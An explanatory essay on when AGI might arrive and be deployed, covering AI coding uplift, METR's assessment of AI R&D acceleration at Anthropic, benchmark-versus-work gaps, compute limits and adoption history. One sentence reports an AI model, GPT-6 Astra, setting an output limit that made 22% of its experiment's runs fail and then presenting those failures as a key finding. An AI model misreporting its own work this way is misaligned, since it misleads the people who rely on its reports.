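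Estimates of how much AI currently speeds up work depend heavily on the method. In a METR trial, developers were 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a trial where they might have to work without it. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's staff estimated an average speedup of 4x. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x is a compromise between such figures.

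Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to that figure and found that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as before 2025, which some of his colleagues dispute. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

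The doubling time comes from the same staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to five months, partly in deference to researchers he respects. They argue that staff probably exaggerate, but that this would distort the doubling time only if the exaggeration were growing. If staff always report twice the true gain, the reported gain still doubles at the same rate as the true one.

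But there are reasons to think the exaggeration does grow. METR (2026) points out that people with AI take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. They feel much faster, though the added work has little value. Cheaper, easier-to-use agents presumably lead to more of this. In May, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions badly.

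By October, the reported gains had become hard to believe. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used the strongest internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. If the present uplift were 12x, Kokotajlo's other inputs would put an Automated Coder four months away. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, and its own estimate for Anthropic in the same month was that overall progress had roughly doubled in speed.

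The assumption of exponential growth is also questionable. If AI did 90% of a programmer's work instantly and none of the remaining 10%, uplift could not exceed 10x. An uplift of 20x requires AI to take over at least 95% of the work. Someone who thinks the last 10% will remain for decades should therefore reject the model rather than adjust its doubling time. Lifland and colleagues instead expect growth to be somewhat faster than exponential. That could happen, since going from 90% to 95% of the work doubles the maximum uplift. The disagreement is about whether AI can take over the last few per cent of the work as it does the rest, and past uplift figures can't settle that.

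Lifland and colleagues were somewhat reassured that methods based on time horizons, coding uplift and AI company revenue all gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. This agreement is weaker support than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for each method.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Neither extrapolation relies on AI improving itself, but many of the earliest dates do. The argument is that AI already helps researchers build better AI, which will help them more, so each improvement will come sooner than the last.

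AI's help with research need not lead to an explosion in progress. That depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of the research. In an invented example where the first step of progress takes 12 months and AI's help makes each step take 70% as long as the one before, the steps take 12, 8.4, 5.9 and 4.1 months, and the total never passes 40 months, however many steps there are. But research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. If each step instead took 10% longer than the last despite AI's help, the steps would take 12, 13.2 and 14.5 months, and progress would slow down.

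The most important evidence for an earlier arrival is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October, held about 15 interviews and examined unpublished data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

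The factor of two comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, leaves out uncertainty about how to do the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x under other reasonable choices, and including every developer's models brought it down to 1.4x. To explain that drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

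Forecasts depend heavily on whether the total speed-up was 1.9x or 1.4x. If AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone sped up progress by about 1.7x in the first case and 1.3x in the second. Lifland and colleagues used 1.7x in November, far above what they had expected in August. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates the AI Futures Project also uses, had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A speed-up of 1.3x would therefore be roughly what at least one well-informed forecaster expected.

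Lifland and colleagues point out that speeding up overall progress by 1.7x would require making researchers more than 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. They extrapolated from METR's estimate and other data in several ways, which gave dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. When the group also required its main model to match a speed-up of only 1.2x in May, the model gave a later date.

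The estimate's most obvious weakness is that outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". Mowshowitz suspects that the redacted evidence is stronger than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed with critics that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality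 of concrete evidence".

The acceleration is also much clearer in models that only Anthropic can use. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could instead fit a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier figure was 1.7x, and that METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

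METR warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But METR said the estimate might also be too low as a guide to the future, because automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

Other causes may explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, although their analysis does not determine how much AI contributed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but AI companies also spend money on things other than training. Anthropic was also catching up with its competitors for part of the period, and a company can often progress faster by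 copying others than by advancing the frontier.

METR's figure of 80% for AI's share is a judgement. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is fairly good, but the evidence that AI caused most of the speedup is weaker, and the evidence that the process will continue to reinforce itself is weaker still. On this last point, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold the company set for this kind of acceleration.

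If AI now speeds up AI research in general, other companies with similar tools should also be moving faster. OpenAI has published the most data. In September, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gave success rates for the tasks that its researchers hand to AI agents:

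- *Tasks that would take a person two to four hours*: 23% in March, 46% in October.
- *Tasks that would take four to eight hours*: 13% in March, 35% in October.

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

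OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60% of the team with agents would do as much as the whole team without them, which implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is a guess by people who like their tools, but it is more believable than 12x.

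The speed-up is barely visible in OpenAI's models so far. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own figure is 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods differ, but taken at face value, the figures imply growth about 17% faster, far below Anthropic's 90%. The article also reports that OpenAI's staff said the main ideas behind the company's latest models still came mostly from people, although one specialist said an agent had suggested important ones. OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of agent use, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

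Google DeepMind's October figures give less support to the feedback argument. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed one model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

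Google's leaders have been more enthusiastic in interviews and on calls with investors. Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (recursive self-improvement), and Sundar Pichai told investors two weeks later that AI was already making training and releases faster, as quoted by The Random Archivist in *2027*. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. Something may have changed after October, or the executives may be describing the same modest contribution more generously than their own measurements justify.

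A small experiment suggests what might hold research agents back. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the group behind AI as Normal Technology, reports on AI agents that were given the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, as written down by the papers' authors, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The human authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data, and they abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats and carried on. They stopped with more than half of the budget for AI use unspent.

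Two papers are a very small sample, and reviewers may not be neutral when they know a machine wrote a paper and have spent months on their own approach. Still, the failures were in judging which results to believe and when to start again, and that judgement is hard to test with tasks that have a checkable answer. METR's index and most other measures of acceleration contain mainly such tasks. The AI Futures Project agrees that this judgement, which it calls research taste, is central, but expects AI to acquire it soon.

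### Benchmarks and real work

All of this evidence would mean less if AI did much better on tests than at work. The writer and investor Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that it does. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026, he calculated the length of task that agents complete successfully 80% of the time when the companies' own staff give them work. It was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were roughly six hours for Google, or 41 times as long, and nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long.

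Forecasters expected some gap between benchmark and real-world horizons. METR times a generally skilled programmer on an unfamiliar task, and an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times unexplained. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

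How much this should delay a forecast depends on whether he is right that the gap is growing. A constant gap of 33 times is about five doublings. That would delay arrival by about a year and a half at one doubling every 3.5 months, or about three years at one every seven months, so a forecast of 2028 would move to the early 2030s at the latest. If the gap keeps widening, benchmark trends can't be used to date AGI.

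OpenAI's data offer some support for the reply to Naam that progress looks slow at 80% success but fast at lower success rates. In October its agents succeeded on 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, compared with 23% in March on tasks half as long. So the length of task on which they succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend.

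One explanation is that some real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a vague request or a broken tool, and these failures keep the success rate below 80% even on short tasks. Another is that researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, which OpenAI says may have affected its figures. Both would make Naam's measure understate the growth in ability. But employers also have to deal with vague requests and broken tools, so those failures still matter for forecasting effects on jobs. Naam's figures also include almost nothing from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

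The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work outside AI companies. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. They gave AI agents the same briefs and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the work. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. All the 2026 models came out after that, so agents can probably do much better now.

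The index also gives no credit to an agent that does nine-tenths of a project well and spoils the rest. It is therefore a reasonable test of whether an agent could replace a freelancer, but a poor test of whether a freelancer with an agent could take on twice as many clients. That increase in capacity could reduce the number of freelancers that clients need long before any agent passes most of the projects.

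## What could push the arrival later?

The trends behind the early dates all relied on a rapidly growing supply of computing power. If that supply grew more slowly, AI would probably improve more slowly too. AGI could also arrive later if AI lacks abilities that extra computing power doesn't bring, if robots lag behind software, or if governments or companies decide to slow down.

### Computing power

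Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a shortage of computing power would delay longer time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on the computing power that goes into training and on the quality of the algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power, so everything depends on one supply. This leads to a simple rule:

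future growth of horizon = past growth of horizon × (future growth of computing power ÷ past growth of computing power)

In the model, if computing power grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. Horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though the rise levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers do not consider this evidence decisive.

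They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes one-month tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because the tasks AI can complete that reliably start out shorter and more of the growth in their length has to happen after the slowdown.

A slowdown therefore delays late forecasts much more than early ones. Suppose AGI requires an 80% horizon of one working year, the horizon was four hours in April 2026, and computing power starts growing half as fast at the end of 2028. If the horizon was doubling every seven months, the slowdown delays AGI from mid-2031 to early 2034. If it was doubling every three and a half months, AI reaches the one-year horizon at about the end of 2028, so the slowdown makes no difference.

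The weakest part of the model is its assumption that only computing power limits research, which rules out AI speeding up its own development. An appendix adds researchers' labour as a second input. If AI supplied more and more of that labour, algorithms could keep improving quickly even as growth in computing power slowed, and the delays would shrink. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this is already happening to some extent, although Mowshowitz points out that the company redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. But even forecasters who expect AI to automate research think computing power matters. In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasting model to account for the need to train a new AI model to benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

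Epoch AI argues that computing power will grow more slowly because bigger projects take longer to build. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. At around $300 billion, the world would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Investors also want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, which would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. It accepts that the effect could be half as large, and some data centres have been built faster, such as xAI's first Colossus, which took 122 days.

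The leading AI companies had not slowed down by late 2026. Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings. The industry as a whole is growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023.

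The AI companies' computing power can grow faster than the world's only if they take a larger share of the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If their capacity grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.6-fold, as it did in the past year, a 25% share would reach 100% in a little over three years, or around 2029. Google, Meta and others want chips too, so the three companies would reach the limit sooner. Their growth would then have to fall to 2.6-fold a year or less. Under the rule above, a horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double about every ten, a much milder slowdown than the one in OpenAI's projections.

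TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026, and its customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, which would force AI companies to choose between serving customers and training new models.

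Electricity looks like a smaller problem, at least until 2030. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, and large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. But Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, found no obstacle before 2030, partly because companies can spread training across several sites.

The same report considered investment the largest uncertainty, since the computing cluster for a leading model in 2030 would cost about $200 billion. It argued that AI revenue could reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year by then, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already made substantial progress toward that level. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies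 that spend more than their operating cash flow depend on lenders and shareholders, who could stop funding them before AGI arrives. A crash in investment could therefore delay AGI longer than construction times would, but there is no good estimate of how long.

### Training data

AI companies may also run out of text. The amount used to train language models has grown 2.7-fold a year, and Epoch AI thought that developers could plausibly exhaust the public stock before 2027. It still expected data to last until 2030, because images, video and audio might enlarge the stock tenfold or more, and AI can generate training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek is thought to have turned tens of millions of tokens (word fragments) of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of practice for its R1 model.

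AI-generated data works best where a computer can check the answer, such as whether a program passes its tests. It is harder to generate useful data for work like an accountant's, which can involve deciding whether a client's explanation is believable. So a shortage of human data might not slow progress on benchmarks much, but it could slow progress in some of the work that AGI has to cover. There is little evidence on how long that slowdown would last.

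### Abilities that AI may lack

*AI in 2030* also warned that extrapolating computing power cannot predict when AGI will arrive, because more computing power had not yet helped with every task. Its example was proving a substantial new theorem without human help. In 2026 OpenAI's AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. AI may therefore quickly gain an ability it lacks today. But computers can check proofs, and the remaining gaps are mostly in work that is harder to check.

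The arrival may come later if AI models struggle to learn on the job. An accountant who has kept a client's books for a year knows things that nobody wrote down. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do and judged the models' work by the same standards. For one task, Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's house style and still made a cluttered chart that communicated badly. Hong and colleagues list picking up patterns from examples among the things that models do worse.

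Other results point the other way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model explores and solves unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model was effectively level with people and had become more efficient at learning. This is strong evidence that AI can learn new rules quickly, but weaker evidence that it could pick up one employer's habits over a year, because the test includes nothing like an office's unwritten knowledge.

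Unreliability on long projects could also delay the arrival. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested agents on professional tasks from more than 50 industries, and popular models scored below 25%. The researchers judged agents "still far from human-level performance" on the hardest tasks, which need reliable work over long periods, as quoted by The College Fix. Newer models do better but are still inconsistent. On a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

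That figure could describe two very different AI accountants. If every question is equally hard, the model gets each one right about 91% of the time, and a person has to check everything because the mistakes could be anywhere. If it always gets the same 37.5% of questions wrong, a firm can learn which they are and give them to a person. The second model might replace more staff despite its lower average accuracy. Unpredictable mistakes also add up. If a set of accounts depends on ten figures and each has a 91% chance of being right, all ten are right only 39% of the time.

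Mistakes are also becoming harder to spot. The Decoder reports on a benchmark of knowledge work in which the leading model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details found only by combining several sources.

Many sceptics think the most serious gap in AI's abilities is judgement, where success is hard to score. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to mark them. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of economically valuable work in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that the tasks are so self-contained that even high scores would not show that AI could automate a whole profession.

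Epoch AI tested models on tasks meant to be closer to real work. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but all the work would have needed revision or been unusable. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested, including the two strongest on Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard for employees.

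These tests come from one small organisation with very specific requirements, so they may be harder than the average office job. AI is also getting better at some of these tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped one, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Their colleague Anson Ho had tried to automate his own job in February 2026. AI failed every task he gave it, but he did not expect that to still be true by the end of the decade.

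If he is right, missing abilities might delay AGI by only a few years. But if AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, as just over half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought, the delay could be decades, because nobody can predict when a breakthrough will happen.

### Robots

Robots matter only to forecasts of AI that can do physical work, such as HLMI.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* says the physical parts of scientific research will probably advance less by 2030 than the digital parts. Robots face a further difficulty outside laboratories and factories. A factory can arrange its parts to suit a robot, but a robot doing plumbing would have to deal with whatever is behind the wall.

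Mistakes also add to the cost of using robots. A robot that handled 1,000 parts in a shift and got 95% of them right would leave 50 for someone to fix, and in plumbing some of those mistakes would flood kitchens. A robot that needed this much correction could easily cost more than a person, in which case it wouldn't count as HLMI.

Existing forecasts suggest that AI able to do physical work will arrive between a few years and about a decade after AGI for desk work. Metaculus puts a household robot at least two years after AGI, and the 2023 survey's date for wiring a house is about ten years after. The researchers in that survey were too pessimistic about mathematics and may be too pessimistic about wiring. AI that can do research might also speed up robotics, but it would still have to test its designs on real pipes, which takes longer than running a program. Factories would then have to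 make the robots in large numbers, which would delay deployment more than arrival.

### A deliberate slowdown

The AI Futures Project's dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. Mowshowitz notes that collective action by companies or governments would lengthen the timelines. Even without it, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

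People in a position to slow development are now discussing it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188* that the leaders of the main technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in the autumn, which allowed the companies to meet and agree on standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since set out what he thinks legislation to pace AI development should include and described steps Anthropic has taken on its own, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. OpenAI has proposed pacing development by tracking perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The AI Futures Project published proposals for American regulation in August.

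None of this has visibly slowed progress toward AGI yet. Mowshowitz describes the White House accord as only "morally binding", and spending on computing power was still growing three- or fourfold a year in November. Companies have held back some models from release, but that delays deployment, not the arrival of AGI.

How long a slowdown would delay AGI depends mostly on who takes part. If Anthropic stopped alone, the delay would be roughly its lead over the next company. If only the United States slowed down, the delay would last until another country caught up, which might take years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. That gap is large, though one site is weak evidence of China's total capacity. An international agreement could delay AGI for as long as governments enforced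 it. A two-year pause in training would probably delay AGI by less than two years, because chip factories would keep running and researchers would have more computing power when they resumed.

### Which delays could last decades

The table ranks the constraints from the shortest likely delay to the longest. The ranges are rough judgements from the evidence above.

| Constraint | Likely delay | What would make it longer |
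|---|---|---|
| Training data | Little or none before 2030 | AI cannot learn hard-to-check work from data it generates |
| Chips, electricity and money | None to about seven years | Investors withdraw before AGI arrives |
| Robots, if AGI includes physical work | A few years to a decade | Robots stay unreliable or expensive outside factories |
| Deliberate slowdown | Months for one company, years for one country | A lasting international agreement |
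| Missing abilities | None to several decades | AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet |

Shortages of chips, electricity and money are unlikely on their own to delay AGI until 2045. A seven-year delay would move a 2030 arrival only to 2037. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 or later probably also has to believe that AI is missing something important, that robots will take a long time or that governments will hold development back.

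One delay can also lengthen another. If AGI needs a new idea, researchers will probably still be looking for it in the 2030s, when slower growth in computing power may limit how many experiments they can run. If current methods are enough, AGI could arrive before the slowdown begins.

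## How long would employers take to put AGI to work?

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labour. Respondents were told to ignore adoption in both questions, so the 69-year gap doesn't measure how long employers would take to put the machines to work.

Much of the gap probably comes from the order and wording of the questions. Respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before they estimated a date for full automation of labour, and thinking about surgeons may well have made that date later. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because it exceeded 60 years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

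People who answered the survey in years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who answered in probabilities put it 34 years away, so rephrasing a question can double the answer. This effect did not create the gap between the 24-year wait for HLMI and the 93-year wait for full automation, because both questions used both formats equally. But the second wait is a little under four times the first, so two other wording effects of that size would account for the gap.

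The date of 2116 is also less reliable than it looks. The half of the sample who gave probabilities usually gave them for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, which reaches only 2073, so any later date for them comes from extending a fitted curve. At a 10% probability, the two forecasts are only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037. Earlier technologies and the behaviour of today's employers are better evidence about deployment than either forecast.

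### Why deployment could take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail that AI will be deployed slowly. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which were important too. They expect it to change the economy only as fast as people and organisations can change, which they think will take decades. Someone has to turn an AI method into products, firms have to decide to use them, and the products then have to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor think these steps would limit the pace even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

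Their main historical example is Paul David's analysis of electrification. Dynamos spread widely, but almost four decades passed between the opening of Edison's first central power station and a clear rise in measured productivity. Factory owners who electrified without changing anything else gained little. The gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. They had to learn how to do this by experimenting.

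The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found a similar lag across many more technologies. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), they studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster, though, and the average includes countries that adopted everything late, so the lag for AI should be shorter in a rich country.

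Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why AI might spread slowly too. One is that where mistakes could do serious harm, organisations test a machine for a long time before relying on it, and regulators often require them to. The health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the internal tests it had relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

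AI can learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Driverless cars, by contrast, took more than two decades to improve, because each round of learning had to be safe before the next could start. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each firm, and firms may refuse to share the data that would let others benefit. An accounting firm would face most of these obstacles, because it holds confidential records, its staff know things about clients that nobody has written down, and someone is held responsible if a tax return is wrong.

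Even free, easy-to-use tools take time to change how people work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it was used in only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

Radiologists have worked with AI for years, and their numbers haven't fallen. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than it did when Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. But a model that reads one kind of scan does only part of a radiologist's job, so this is weak evidence about AI that could do all of it.

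### Why it could take only a few years

People who expect fast deployment can accept the history of electricity and still deny that AGI would follow the same course. They often picture a "drop-in remote worker", a phrase Tawil quotes. This AI would read the same files, join the same calls and answer to the same manager as the person it replaced, so a firm that already employs a remote bookkeeper would have little to reorganise.

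Employers would also have strong reasons to switch. AI can work around the clock and requires no healthcare or payroll taxes, while top lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn't triggered mass layoffs — yet*, Harvard economist Doug Elmendorf doubts that appeals to protect workers would change companies' desire to produce at the lowest possible cost.

New competitors could speed up adoption further. Tawil notes that people alarmed about AI expect businesses built around it to push older firms into faster layoffs. The argument for slow adoption is mostly about how long existing firms take to change their habits, a delay new firms don't face. If an accounting firm founded in 2031 charged half the usual fee, its older rivals might have to adopt AI within a couple of years or lose their clients.

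Even on the alarmed view, licensing rules would protect some professions, and people would direct the AI and check its work for a while, particularly in law, medicine and finance. Firms in those fields might keep their senior staff but hire far fewer juniors.

### Do the old lags apply to a technology that can install itself?

David's 40 years run from the first central power station to a visible effect in the productivity statistics, so they already include deployment, the economic response and detection. A forecaster who allows 40 years for deployment and then adds time for wages to respond and for statistics to show the change is counting some of the delay twice.

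A more basic difference is that an electric motor could not redesign a factory, whereas AGI could do much of the work of adapting a firm to use it. It could write the software that connects it to the firm's records, draft new procedures and train the staff. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is a poor comparison. When machines replaced muscle, people turned to brain work, and it is unclear what they would turn to if machines did that too. The comparison is also poor for deployment, because people did the brain work of adapting to every earlier technology.

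AGI would not shorten every delay equally. The judgements in this table are rough.

| Cause of delay | How much AGI would shorten it |
|---|---|
| Connecting AI to a firm's software | A lot, since AGI could write the code |
| Reorganising work | A lot where AI takes over a whole remote job, less where people and AI share one |
| Learning a firm's unwritten habits | Partly, since every copy in a firm could use what one copy learned, but other firms might get no benefit |
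| Testing where mistakes are dangerous | A little, since some failures appear only with real patients or real money |
| Licensing, liability and privacy law | Very little, since courts and legislatures set their own pace |
| Physical work | Only after factories have built enough robots |

The remaining delay also depends on how AGI is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition lets AI fall short on up to a tenth of non-physical tasks. Those could include winning a client's trust or noticing that an explanation doesn't make sense. An accounting firm would have to rearrange its work around these gaps, whereas with HLMI it would have much less to rearrange.

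People who expect AGI to arrive late because they set a high standard for it should therefore expect faster deployment. The fifty-year forecaster in the earlier calculation put arrival in 2045 and allowed 20 years for deployment. If that person chose 2045 because they were waiting for AI to learn a client's habits as well as a human does, the arrival date already includes some of those 20 years.

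### What employers were doing in 2026

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has surveyed firms in New York and northern New Jersey about AI every August since 2024. Its *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 61% of service firms had used AI in the previous six months, up from 25% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. Among manufacturers, the share rose from 16% in 2024 to 26% in 2025 and 51% in 2026. These figures exclude firms that used AI only to search for information. The odds that a service firm uses AI have at least doubled each year, and if they keep doubling, more than 90% of service firms will use it by 2029.

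Use within firms was much more limited. At the median service firm that had adopted AI, 17% of workers used it, and at the median manufacturer 7%. If all service firms were the same size and had close to the median share of workers using AI, about one service worker in ten would have been using it. Three-quarters of service firms and more than 90% of manufacturers described their investment as minimal to modest, which could mean they used only free tools. 15% of service firms and no manufacturers had committed significant resources.

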